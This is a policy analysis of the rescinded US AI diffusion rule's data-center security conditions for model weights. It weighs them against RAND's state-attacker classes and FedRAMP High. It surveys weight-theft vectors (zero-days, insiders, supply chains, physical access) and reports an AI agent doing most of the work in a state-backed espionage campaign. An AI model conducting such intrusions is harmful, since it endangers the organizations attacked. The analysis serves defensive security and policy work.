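# The AI diffusion rule's data-center security requirements: could they have withstood state attackers?

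## What did the AI diffusion rule ask of data centers abroad?

The AI diffusion rule was a US export regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, formally titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended existing controls on advanced AI chips and added a new control on the most advanced closed models. A company that wanted to keep such a model in a data center outside the United States had to meet security conditions for the computer systems, the building and the staff. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Whether a data center that met the conditions could have kept out a hostile state's intelligence service is still an open question.

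An intruder in such a building would want to copy the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says these numbers make some operations inside the model count more heavily than others. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without repeating that training. According to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, when a developer releases weights on purpose, other people can adapt the model to uses outside the developer's scope, usually with far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch would take. A thief can do the same. The thief can also try to undo any training that made the model refuse certain requests, and the developer's monitoring of its users doesn't cover the stolen copy.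 Because the original file stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft for a long time.

A ban on windows is a little unusual in an export regulation, because export law mostly deals with shipments. An exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the item, the destination and the buyer. This process suits model weights badly, since a copy can cross a border over a network cable. The copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes a warning from BIS to cloud companies about this problem (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS wrote that helping a customer from outside a short list of allied countries to train an advanced model created a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature". If the border doesn't stop a copy, protecting the weights depends on securing the place where they are stored.

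BIS could already regulate such places through its validated end user (VEU) program. BIS approves a recipient in advance, and suppliers can then ship to that recipient without a license for each shipment. In return, the recipient accepts conditions and reviews. BIS had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split data-center VEUs into two types. A universal VEU had to come from the United States or a close ally, and could build in most of the world under one authorization. A national VEU could come from any country outside the arms-embargoed group, but needed a separate authorization for each country where it built. Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations listed the conditions for both types, and BIS reused three of its paragraphs (14, 15 and 18) as the conditions for storing weights.

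BIS allowed a national VEU to build up to 5.06 billion units of total processing performance, its measure of chip power, in one country by 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which would put the ceiling at about 320,000 chips. Universal VEUs had no such cap, though they could place at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any single country outside the allied group. BIS also promised, in the text that AGORA reproduces, to require nothing beyond Supplement No. 10 for approval of universal VEUs. National VEUs could face more requirements, depending on the location's risks.

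### Which weights the rule controlled

The rule placed model weights under a new export classification, 4E091. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control initially applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models, so the control covered no existing model in January 2025.

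The rule covered only closed models, not those whose weights the developer had published for anyone to download, and Supplement No. 10 ended with an exemption for intentional publication. The threshold could also rise as open models improved, which could release some closed models from control. 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations if its training used less computing than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.

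BIS had a separate test for closed models built on open ones, controlling them only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose a company took an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and added 5 × 10^25 of its own. The extra training is more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations but less than 25 percent of the total, so the company's version stays uncontrolled.

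Classification 4E091 also covered weights that a foreign developer trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law, even after the model was fine-tuned or compressed. "Controlled weights" below means weights in this classification.

### Where a validated end user could keep them

Paragraph 8 of Supplement No. 10, in the text that BIS posted, set the rules for where a VEU could store controlled weights. The first test was the country. A VEU could not store them in a restricted destination, meaning Macau or any of the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which include China and Russia, regardless of who owned the building.

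The VEU could use a facility in a listed country without meeting any further test in paragraph 8. The list had 19 entries: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe.

In all other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, two more conditions applied. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country had to own or operate the facility, and the facility had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 by 15 January 2026. Because operating the facility was enough, a US company could run its servers in a hall owned by a local landlord. An Indian company with national VEU status could install controlled chips in its own halls in India, but could not keep controlled weights there unless a company from a listed country operated the facility.

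Paragraph 7 kept the training of controlled models inside the listed countries, but companies could still run finished models elsewhere and fine-tune them there, using up to 25 percent of the original training operations. A data center needs a working copy of the weights to answer users' queries, so serving customers from local chips meant more copies in more countries.

### Whether allies and companies outside the program were bound

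Read alone, paragraph 8 suggests that a data center in Germany or Japan could hold controlled weights without meeting any security conditions. It also covers only VEUs, which leaves open what a developer without that status had to do. Law firms' summaries of the rule disagree about where the storage conditions applied. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) tied them to destinations with a heightened risk of diversion, in which controlled items pass from an approved holder to a forbidden one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* applied them to weights stored anywhere outside the United States.

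The regulation's wording supports Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's reading. Paragraph 8 restricts what a VEU may do but does not authorize anyone to export weights. To export them, a company needed an individual license or a license exception, which is a standing permission to export for anyone who meets its terms. Perkins Coie found only one exception that covered weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA).

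*License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the government's online code (eCFR), allows chips, and the software and technology that go with them, to be sent to companies from listed countries that are also located in one. A separate clause covers model weights. It allows them to be sent to recipients from listed countries as long as the recipients are located outside the restricted destinations and the weights will be stored "in a facility that complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18". The clause makes no exception for facilities in allied countries, and it applies "regardless of whether the facility is designated as a VEU" (validated end user).

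There is some room for doubt, because the clause is titled "additional authorization" and BIS wrote that the exception "also" authorizes these exports. A lawyer could argue that weights were already free to move between allies and that the clause only added the rest of the world. That argument fails because the opening sentence lists what it covers by paragraph number, and the paragraph for weights is not on the list.

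So a US developer that wanted to use AIA to put its weights in a rented hall in Frankfurt needed a facility there that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, just as it did in Mumbai. Its VEU status made no difference. For a facility that fell short, it could have applied for an individual license. BIS had announced a presumption of denial for companies from outside the listed countries but stated no presumption for companies from inside them, and nobody can now say how strict it would have been. A copy kept in the developer's own US data center involved no export, and AIA set no conditions for it.

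AIA required less paperwork for weights than for chips. Before shipping chips, an exporter had to get a signed certification from the recipient and, for large quantities, file it with BIS. AIA required neither step for weights. The exporter judged for itself whether the facility complied, with the help of the yearly outside attestation that paragraph 14 called for.

### What the security paragraphs contained

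Six of the 19 numbered paragraphs in Supplement No. 10, paragraphs 13 to 18, set out security requirements. A VEU had to meet all six, while a company that only wanted to store controlled weights under AIA had to meet three.

| Paragraph | Main requirement | Needed to store weights | Needed for VEU status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13. Ownership | No ownership, control or influence from restricted destinations | No | Yes |
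| 14. Baseline security | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for unclassified federal cloud data; yearly outside attestation; physical protection | Yes | Yes |
| 15. AI-specific cybersecurity | Usage logs, dedicated storage devices for weights, limits on how fast data can leave | Yes | Yes |
| 16. Transit | Chain of custody and anti-tampering measures for chips on their way to the site | No | Yes |
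| 17. Disposal | Verifiable wiping and disposal of old chips | No | Yes |
| 18. Personnel | Vetting of staff with unescorted access; a program against insider threats | Yes | Yes |

Under this split, a company outside the VEU program could store controlled weights without the ownership review in paragraph 13, although its headquarters or ultimate parent still had to be in a listed country. It also did not have to follow the shipping rules in paragraph 16. BIS wrote those rules to protect the chips, but hardware tampered with in transit also endangers the weights that later run on it. BIS's right to audit facilities (paragraph 11) and its power to revoke VEU status (paragraph 19) also applied only to companies in the program.

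Several companies could share responsibility even inside the program. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* acknowledged that one firm might own the building while others guarded it, owned the chips or handled the computer security. The chips' owner was to apply for VEU status. If it could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other firms, and BIS could ask for their written assurances.

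### From publication to rescission

BIS gave companies time to prepare. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, but most duties began only on 15 May 2025. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, and applicants for VEU status had to certify that they would meet that deadline.

BIS never enforced these requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. But a press release could not repeal the regulation, and the repeal took another year and a half. BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS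 Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The published plan for that rule was to rescind parts of the framework. In May 2026 GAO found that the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it for review, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The text of AIA was still in the federal code in August 2026, so the security conditions had formally come due in January 2026, although no official would act on a breach.

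BIS ended the diffusion rule with a new interim final rule, issued on 15 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November. It removed classification 4E091, the provision on weights produced abroad, License Exception AIA and the data-center VEU program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It mainly governs who may buy advanced chips or rent their computing power remotely, and none of the main changes that Holland & Knight lists is a security condition for storing weights.

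The conditions therefore have no track record. No assessor ever certified a facility under paragraph 14, so no attacker ever tested a certified one. A company may have built a data center to the conditions voluntarily, but without an assessor's report or a known attack, we would learn little from it about how well the conditions work. The available evidence is indirect: the wording of the conditions, the standards that BIS borrowed for them, and what state attackers have done to systems under similar standards.

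## What can a top-tier state attacker do?

The term "state attacker" covers very different levels of effort. An intelligence service could spend an afternoon sending fake login pages to a data center's staff, or years and hundreds of millions of dollars getting inside the same building. Security that stops the first attack may do nothing against the second, so to judge whether BIS's conditions would have kept a state out, we first need a way to describe how much effort the state was making.

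Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, estimates what each class could do, and describes five levels of security to match. These levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so they don't measure protection against sabotage.

RAND drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. The interviews matter because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-funded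 state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check those accounts, so readers have to take some of RAND's claims about states on trust.

### Five classes of attack

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation rather than an organization, so one intelligence agency can run operations in several classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same definitions and extends RAND's method from model weights to the techniques behind AI models.

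| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
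| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

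OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have little money or hacking skill but already have access. The classes are cumulative, so a state running an OC4 operation can also recruit such an insider.

According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred full-size operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion, which seems within reach for a large state. The US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. In 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and 10,000 is about 6 percent of that. He had a reason to choose a large number, because he was addressing the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget, but even a much smaller workforce would be enough.

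By the same count, one OC5 operation would occupy less than 1 percent of China's hackers, so a staff shortage alone can't explain why OC5 operations are rare. Other factors probably matter more. An OC5 team needs people whose knowledge is years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation also puts secret tools at risk, because a victim who discovers the intrusion can expose a technique the state was using elsewhere.

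### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that help an attacker reach the weights or copy them out. It included a vector if it found a real-world case, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely to work.

| Group | Vectors | Examples |
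|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting flaws that the victim has not patched, or that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in encryption, deliberate backdoors in products |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, extra copies of the weights with weaker protection |
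| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, reconstructing a model through its public interface |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment or code, vendors that hold sensitive information |
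| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job candidates |

States have an advantage in software attacks because they can stockpile zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet found or fixed. A state that already has a zero-day pays very little to use it on one more target. RAND therefore considers it misleading to say that breaking into a machine through the Chrome browser costs a state $500,000, even if that is the price of a suitable zero-day.

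States also differ in how they get these tools. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, reports that US agencies buy through large contractors and insist on accuracy and stealth, which steers them toward expensive zero-days. China's government outsources operations, signs shorter contracts and keeps using flaws after they become publicly known. A data center that installs updates slowly therefore gives Chinese operators more time to use tools they already have. Old flaws can do serious damage. The breach of LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

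In a supply chain attack, the attacker gets in through equipment the data center buys, code written elsewhere, or a vendor that holds sensitive information. The attack can succeed even if the data center's own staff make no mistakes. RAND advises monitoring the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, even for defending against well-organized criminals.

Physical attacks range in cost from a $180 USB cable to a military takeover. RAND says the cable gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into, though someone has to get it into the building. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden, but RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. This matters for the diffusion rule because RAND's scale understates the danger to a data center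 abroad if the host government is the thief or is helping the thief.

An attacker can also recruit insiders. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. Similarly, in the later study of AI techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1. That finding applies only partly to weights. An employee can remember a training technique and describe it to someone else, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a recruit inside a data center still needs a way to get the file out.

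### What the feasibility scores measure

RAND gave each attack vector a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The experts first made their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them in workshops. RAND published a rounded average, which was rough because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND asked the experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, and it set aside opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

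The experts estimated how likely it was that the most capable attacker in the class could use the vector successfully in one operation. They were to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, unless the vector was a way around a particular defense. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. The estimate also allowed for the attacker deciding the attempt was too costly or risky.

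The scores describe single steps against a weaker target, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that a state would steal weights from a guarded data center. They also leave out repeated attempts. If one operation had a 5 percent chance of success, twenty independent operations would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a defender may learn from the first one, but a state that fails once can usually try again.

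The averages are also least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and human recruitment. They were especially divided about access to large numbers of zero-days and about reading signals that leak from equipment. A middling average in those areas could mean that most experts thought the attack fairly feasible, or that half thought it easy and half thought it nearly impossible.

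The scores are more useful for separating states from other attackers. RAND found eight vectors with a score of 1 for OC1 through OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight. RAND used the same cutoff to build its security levels, placing each defense at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1. This rule is cautious because a score of 2 is enough to add a defense.

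### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker that it should stop:

- **SL1** can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2** can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2).
- **SL3** can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- **SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
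- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of measures it estimated to be the minimum for reaching the goal. A data center could implement every measure on the SL4 list and still fall short of the goal, losing its weights to an ordinary state operation, if the experts misjudged what was needed. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

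Even the goals of RAND's security levels are imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded a developer's promise of security roughly equal to SL2, criticized RAND for attaching no probability to the word "likely". For SL5, RAND doesn't claim that the defense is even "likely" to succeed. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and saw no way to use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

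SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by the most capable states, such as China and Russia. SL4 is for the operations that such a state runs a hundred times a year, and SL5 is for the handful that it cares about most. A company that stops at SL4 is assuming that its weights aren't among any leading state's top priorities, but it can't know what those priorities are.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, which would make defending against states much cheaper than RAND's lists imply. Others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, SL5 can't be reached, and a regulation could at most make theft slower or more expensive.

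### How much effort would the weights attract?

RAND doesn't say which level a leading model needs. One way to judge this is to compare the cost of stealing a model with the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An OC4 operation costs at most $10 million, so a state that expected to succeed could have saved most of the training cost by stealing either model. An OC5 operation could cost $1 billion, about five times the estimate for Gemini Ultra. A state that only wanted to save the training cost would rarely pay for a full OC5 operation.

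A state probably has reasons to steal model weights beyond saving money. A country under chip controls may be unable to train an equivalent model at any reasonable price, even if it has enough chips to run a stolen copy. The diffusion rule's threshold was high enough that the weights it covered would also have cost more to reproduce than GPT-4's. A state might pay far more than the training cost if the model offered a military or intelligence advantage that its rivals already had.

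Stolen weights lose value quickly, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, by the end of a two-year operation, the thief could match the stolen model with about one-eighth of its original training computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some stolen techniques could be more valuable than any single model, because a thief can apply them to successive generations of models. A state that could mount only one operation costing a billion dollars might prefer to steal techniques.

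I don't find this decisive, though, because an intruder who gets inside a data center can steal more than one model. RAND says that most skilled, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. If a developer keeps sending its newest weights to the same facility, an intruder who stays hidden can copy each new model as it arrives.

My best guess is that states would use OC4 operations to go after any controlled weights, and could use an OC5 operation for a model with clear military or intelligence value. The choice also depends on the defense, because a state has no reason to use its best tools on a data center it can enter with ordinary ones. It also needs only one copy of the weights, so if a developer guarded its US copy well and its foreign copy poorly, even a top-priority theft might be a routine OC4 operation against the foreign site.

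### What AI adds to weaker attackers

RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024. AI systems have since become much better at hacking, so a criminal group might now be able to operate at the level of a state, or a lone hacker at the level of a criminal group.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, found a significant improvement on simulations of this kind. The version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview tested then completed the range in three of ten attempts. By May,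 AISI reported, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten and had also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

AISI's ranges were easier than a real target in some important ways. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access. A data center holding controlled weights should at least have people watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from the April tests that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

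There is good evidence that AI has made attackers at the bottom of the scale more capable. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots from August 2025 made no statistically significant difference to people who had eight hours to work on hacking challenges. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same challenges. Given simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. An OC1 attacker with such an agent can do some of what used to require an OC2 professional, at least against systems with known, unpatched flaws.

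The case for a jump from OC3 to OC4 is much weaker. Ten professionals working for three months put in about 5,000 hours, and a hundred working for a year put in about 200,000. "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours, so even a perfect score would cover only a small part of either operation. Much of what distinguishes OC4 is also unrelated to hacking skill. A criminal group with an excellent AI model still lacks legal cover and a state's power to intercept communications. It may be able to hire people for bribery or burglary, but the model won't do that work. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that future autonomous agents could spread advanced hacking ability to criminals and poorer states. That may happen, but it would close only part of the gap between OC3 and OC4.

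In November 2025, Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* reports that Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the offensive work. Humans picked the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved further actions. These attackers already had a state behind them, so the campaign shows how a state can save labor. It does not show that AI can give amateurs a state's abilities, though people sometimes treat it as proof of that.

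For weights in a foreign data center, I think the labor saving is the more worrying change. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has limited what states achieve through cyber operations more than anything else, and that AI eases this shortage. If humans do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain is surely smaller, since the human share includes the hardest decisions and defenders can use AI too. Even so, a state could now go after more targets, including a data center that it would have passed over in 2024 for lack of people.

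## Does FedRAMP High protect against state attackers?

FedRAMP High probably wouldn't protect against state attackers by itself. FedRAMP is the US government program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, and FedRAMP High is its strictest list of safeguards for unclassified data. BIS built paragraph 14 of its conditions on that list. A data center that implemented every safeguard would be harder to break into than most commercial ones. But the list is based on how much harm a loss would do, which doesn't depend on whether the thief is a lone hacker or one of RAND's OC4 teams, with a hundred people and $10 million.

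### From a harm rating to a list of safeguards

The method comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. An organization first uses a federal standard called FIPS 199 to rate the damage that would follow if outsiders read its data (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity) or if nobody could use it (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high, and high means the damage could be severe or catastrophic.

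The highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) calls this the high water mark and justifies it on the grounds that a failure in one respect usually spreads to the others. For example, an agency's flood-warning system might rate low on confidentiality because anyone may read the warnings, but high on integrity and availability because a false or missing warning could kill people. The agency would therefore start from the high-impact baseline, including its safeguards for confidentiality.

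Each baseline is a selection from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards, which NIST calls controls. Many controls have optional additions called enhancements, and the catalogue has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in total. For example, CM-7 requires an organization to switch off functions it doesn't need. Its enhancement CM-7(5) requires that computers run only programs on an approved list.

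FedRAMP adapts NIST's baselines to cloud services. When it adopted the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, its High baseline had 410 entries, compared with 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. The High list in FedRAMP's new rules (2026) has 409. The provider documents how it carries out each entry, and a third-party assessor (3PAO), a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes, tests whether it does.

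Some entries on the High list are directly relevant to the theft of weights. They include multi-factor login, blocking network traffic by default, preventing exfiltration (copying data out without permission), searching traffic for hidden exfiltration, and handling incidents that involve insiders. FedRAMP added the entries on exfiltration and insider incidents, which are not in NIST's high-impact baseline.

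Many other entries in the baseline do little to prevent theft. Thirty-five of the 409 concern contingency planning, such as backups and alternate sites, and others cover fire, water damage and emergency lighting. These entries make sense in a general-purpose baseline, but because it includes them, the total of 409 is a poor measure of how hard theft would be.

### FedRAMP's new classes in 2026

In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced its three impact levels with four certification classes. Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D. Class A is new, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes it as a transitional class for providers that plan to move up. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), the classes replace labels based on FIPS 199 categories. *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult,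 says each agency still uses those categories to rate its own system before it decides whether a certified service is good enough.

FedRAMP is phasing out certification against the control list, known as Rev5, in favor of a path called 20x, which relies much more on automated checks. For Class D, the 20x rules require at least four automated methods of checking each security indicator and 18 months of past results. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave opening dates in August 2026 for Classes A, B and C, but none for Class D. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

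If the diffusion rule had stayed in place, BIS would probably have had to rewrite paragraph 14, because its conditions were tied to a label that FedRAMP dropped within 18 months and to a control list that may not last the decade.

### What paragraph 14 asked for

BIS required foreign data centers to comply with NIST SP 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High" and to add nine named controls, but it did not require them to obtain FedRAMP's approval. A provider seeking FedRAMP Class D certification needs a federal agency to examine the service and sign a letter authorizing its use, so an official has to accept the remaining risk. Paragraph 14 replaced that decision with the assessor's attestation, which the company only had to make available to BIS.

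Companies had to treat controlled weights and proprietary techniques used in advanced training as data rated High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A High rating for confidentiality alone would have put the data under the High baseline.

High availability is an odd priority for weights, since a developer that loses one copy can load another. It may even make theft easier, because the High list calls for backups and an alternate storage site, and RAND counts extra copies with weaker protection among the ways to reach the weights. A careful company could have kept its backup in a well-guarded US data center, but paragraph 14 didn't require this.

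BIS accepted the yearly attestation only from firms that FedRAMP recognized and that had already completed the certification of a High cloud service. In *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, Coalfire, an accredited assessor, offered to do this work and said it had assessed 114 products on FedRAMP's marketplace.

Experience helps, but the company being assessed normally hires the assessor and can replace it with a more lenient one. The assessor also checks whether safeguards exist and work as described, not whether they would stop a particular intruder. The High list requires penetration tests by an independent team and red-team exercises, in which hired attackers imitate real ones. These come closest to testing the safeguards against an adversary, but a hired team usually has a few people and a few weeks, so its failure to get in is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an operation with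 a hundred people and a year.

BIS's nine extra controls varied in value. The table's last column compares them with FedRAMP's High list as of July 2026.

| Control | What it demands | Already on the High list? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant access according to job roles | No |
| AT-2(1) | Train staff with practical exercises, such as fake phishing emails | No |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the building's entry controls | No |
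| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of forbidden programs and block them | No, but the list has a stricter version |
| CM-11(2) | Let users install software only if they hold privileged status | No |
| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center, a team that watches for attacks and responds to them | No |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances around the clock | No |
| PM-3 | Budget for security and privacy | No |
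| PS-7 | Set security rules for contractors' staff and check that they follow them | Yes |

PS-7 already applied to any High service, so naming it again changed nothing. CM-7(4) also adds little. It blocks only programs on a list of forbidden ones, so a state can easily get past it by writing new malware that nobody has seen before. The High list already includes CM-7(5), which blocks everything except approved programs.

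PM-3 won't stop an intruder directly, but it addresses a small gap in NIST's baselines, which assume that an organization has the money and people to carry them out. NIST notes that this assumption can be a problem outside the federal government. Facility penetration tests and guards belong with the other conditions for the building. Role-based access and limits on installing software help if an attacker steals an ordinary employee's account, but much less if the account belongs to an administrator.

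The security operations center looks like the most useful of the nine against a state, because its staff can notice an intruder who has got past every other defense. In 2023 the State Department's center detected Chinese intruders in Microsoft's cloud after Microsoft had missed them.

The catalogue also has entries that fit state attackers more closely. AT-2(5) requires training staff about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue a target for a long time. RA-10 requires a team to hunt for intruders who have slipped past the defenses. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve a sensitive action, which could have applied to copying the weights. None of the three is on FedRAMP's High list or among BIS's nine.

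### A baseline without an adversary

A High rating means that losing a company's data would cause severe harm. It doesn't reflect who might try to steal the data, how many people they would assign or how long they would keep trying. Two companies with the same rating get the same baseline security controls, even if one is worried about criminals and the other has model weights that a foreign intelligence service badly wants.

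NIST's baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats within an organization. NIST says that an organization where either is present likely needs additional controls from the catalogue. Both threats plainly apply to a data center with controlled weights. The baselines also do not address the handling of classified information, and the US government has separate guidance for national security systems.

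NIST's caveat about persistent threats matters even if it concerns only attackers who are already inside, as the phrase "within organizations" might suggest. The High baseline could then still do a good job of keeping them out, but such intruders can stay hidden for years, so a defense against them has to work after they have entered.

A better defense of FedRAMP is that it considered attackers when it drew up its own version. Schellman, a firm that sells compliance services, reports that FedRAMP scored each control in the fifth revision on how well it prevents, detects or responds to each technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue drawn from real attacks. Many of these techniques come from state operations, so the High list reflects some of what states do.

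This still does not specify an adversary. A criminal and a state may both steal passwords, but the state can try for longer, use better tools, and combine the theft with bribery or cable tapping. ATT&CK also covers only what has become public, so it omits most of the best-funded state attacks known to RAND's experts.

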